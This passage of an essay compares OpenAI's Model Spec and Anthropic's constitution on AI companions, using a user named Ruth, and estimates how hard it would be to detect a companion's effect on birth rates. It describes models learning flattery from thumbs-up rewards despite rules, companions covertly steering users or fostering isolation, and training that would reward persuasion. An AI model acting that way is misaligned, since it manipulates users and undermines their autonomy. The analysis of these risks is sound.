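In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule to the Model Spec that its models should support people's connections with others and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance, even when someone treats the model as a companion. The Spec also says a model should not steer people towards an agenda of its own, and it leaves decisions about a user's life to the user.

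Under either set of rules, Ruth's companion could ask about her friends and would have to answer honestly about fertility. Anthropic's rules give the companion more room to raise her old plan unprompted, because under them Claude should attend to people's long-term flourishing. OpenAI's rules would probably allow this too if Ruth had told the companion that she wanted children, since it would then be serving her goal. Neither set would allow the companion to secretly push her towards motherhood.

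Writing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The Model Spec already told models not to flatter people when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. If a company also rewards thumbs-up ratings, a model may learn to flatter people despite the rule. The experiments on flattery and the study of Claude conversations used models from before January 2026, so they don't show whether the constitution has made a difference.

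### Beyond the single user

Hindsight feedback is the only one of these remedies that researchers have trained into a model and tested on people, and it considers only one customer at a time. Broader proposals remain untested. Anderson and colleagues would add penalties for harm to other people and check whether a model challenges some groups more than others. Denton and colleagues want developers to state whose welfare they count and over what period. Kanwal and Tran note that people who share a social world change one another's preferences, and Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to the combined preferences of a group. Anthropic's constitution says that a model talking to so many people could affect society by nudging them all in the same direction. None of these proposals sets a target population size or explains how to choose one.

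An effect on births could be important even if no user could notice it. Suppose a companion lowered the average number of children among its users by 0.03, so that three women in every hundred had one child fewer. Across 20 million women, that would mean 600,000 fewer births. Researchers would need about 25,000 women in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, assuming the number of children per woman has a standard deviation of 1.2. They would also have to follow the women for about fifteen years, and the company would have replaced the model many times by then.

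A faster study could measure what usually comes before having children, such as how often users go out, meet people and form relationships. A company could compare versions of its companion this way within a year and drop any version that made users more isolated. But it should be careful about rewarding a model for births, because training would then favour whatever persuaded women to have children, and the new mothers, like Bob, might approve of it afterwards.
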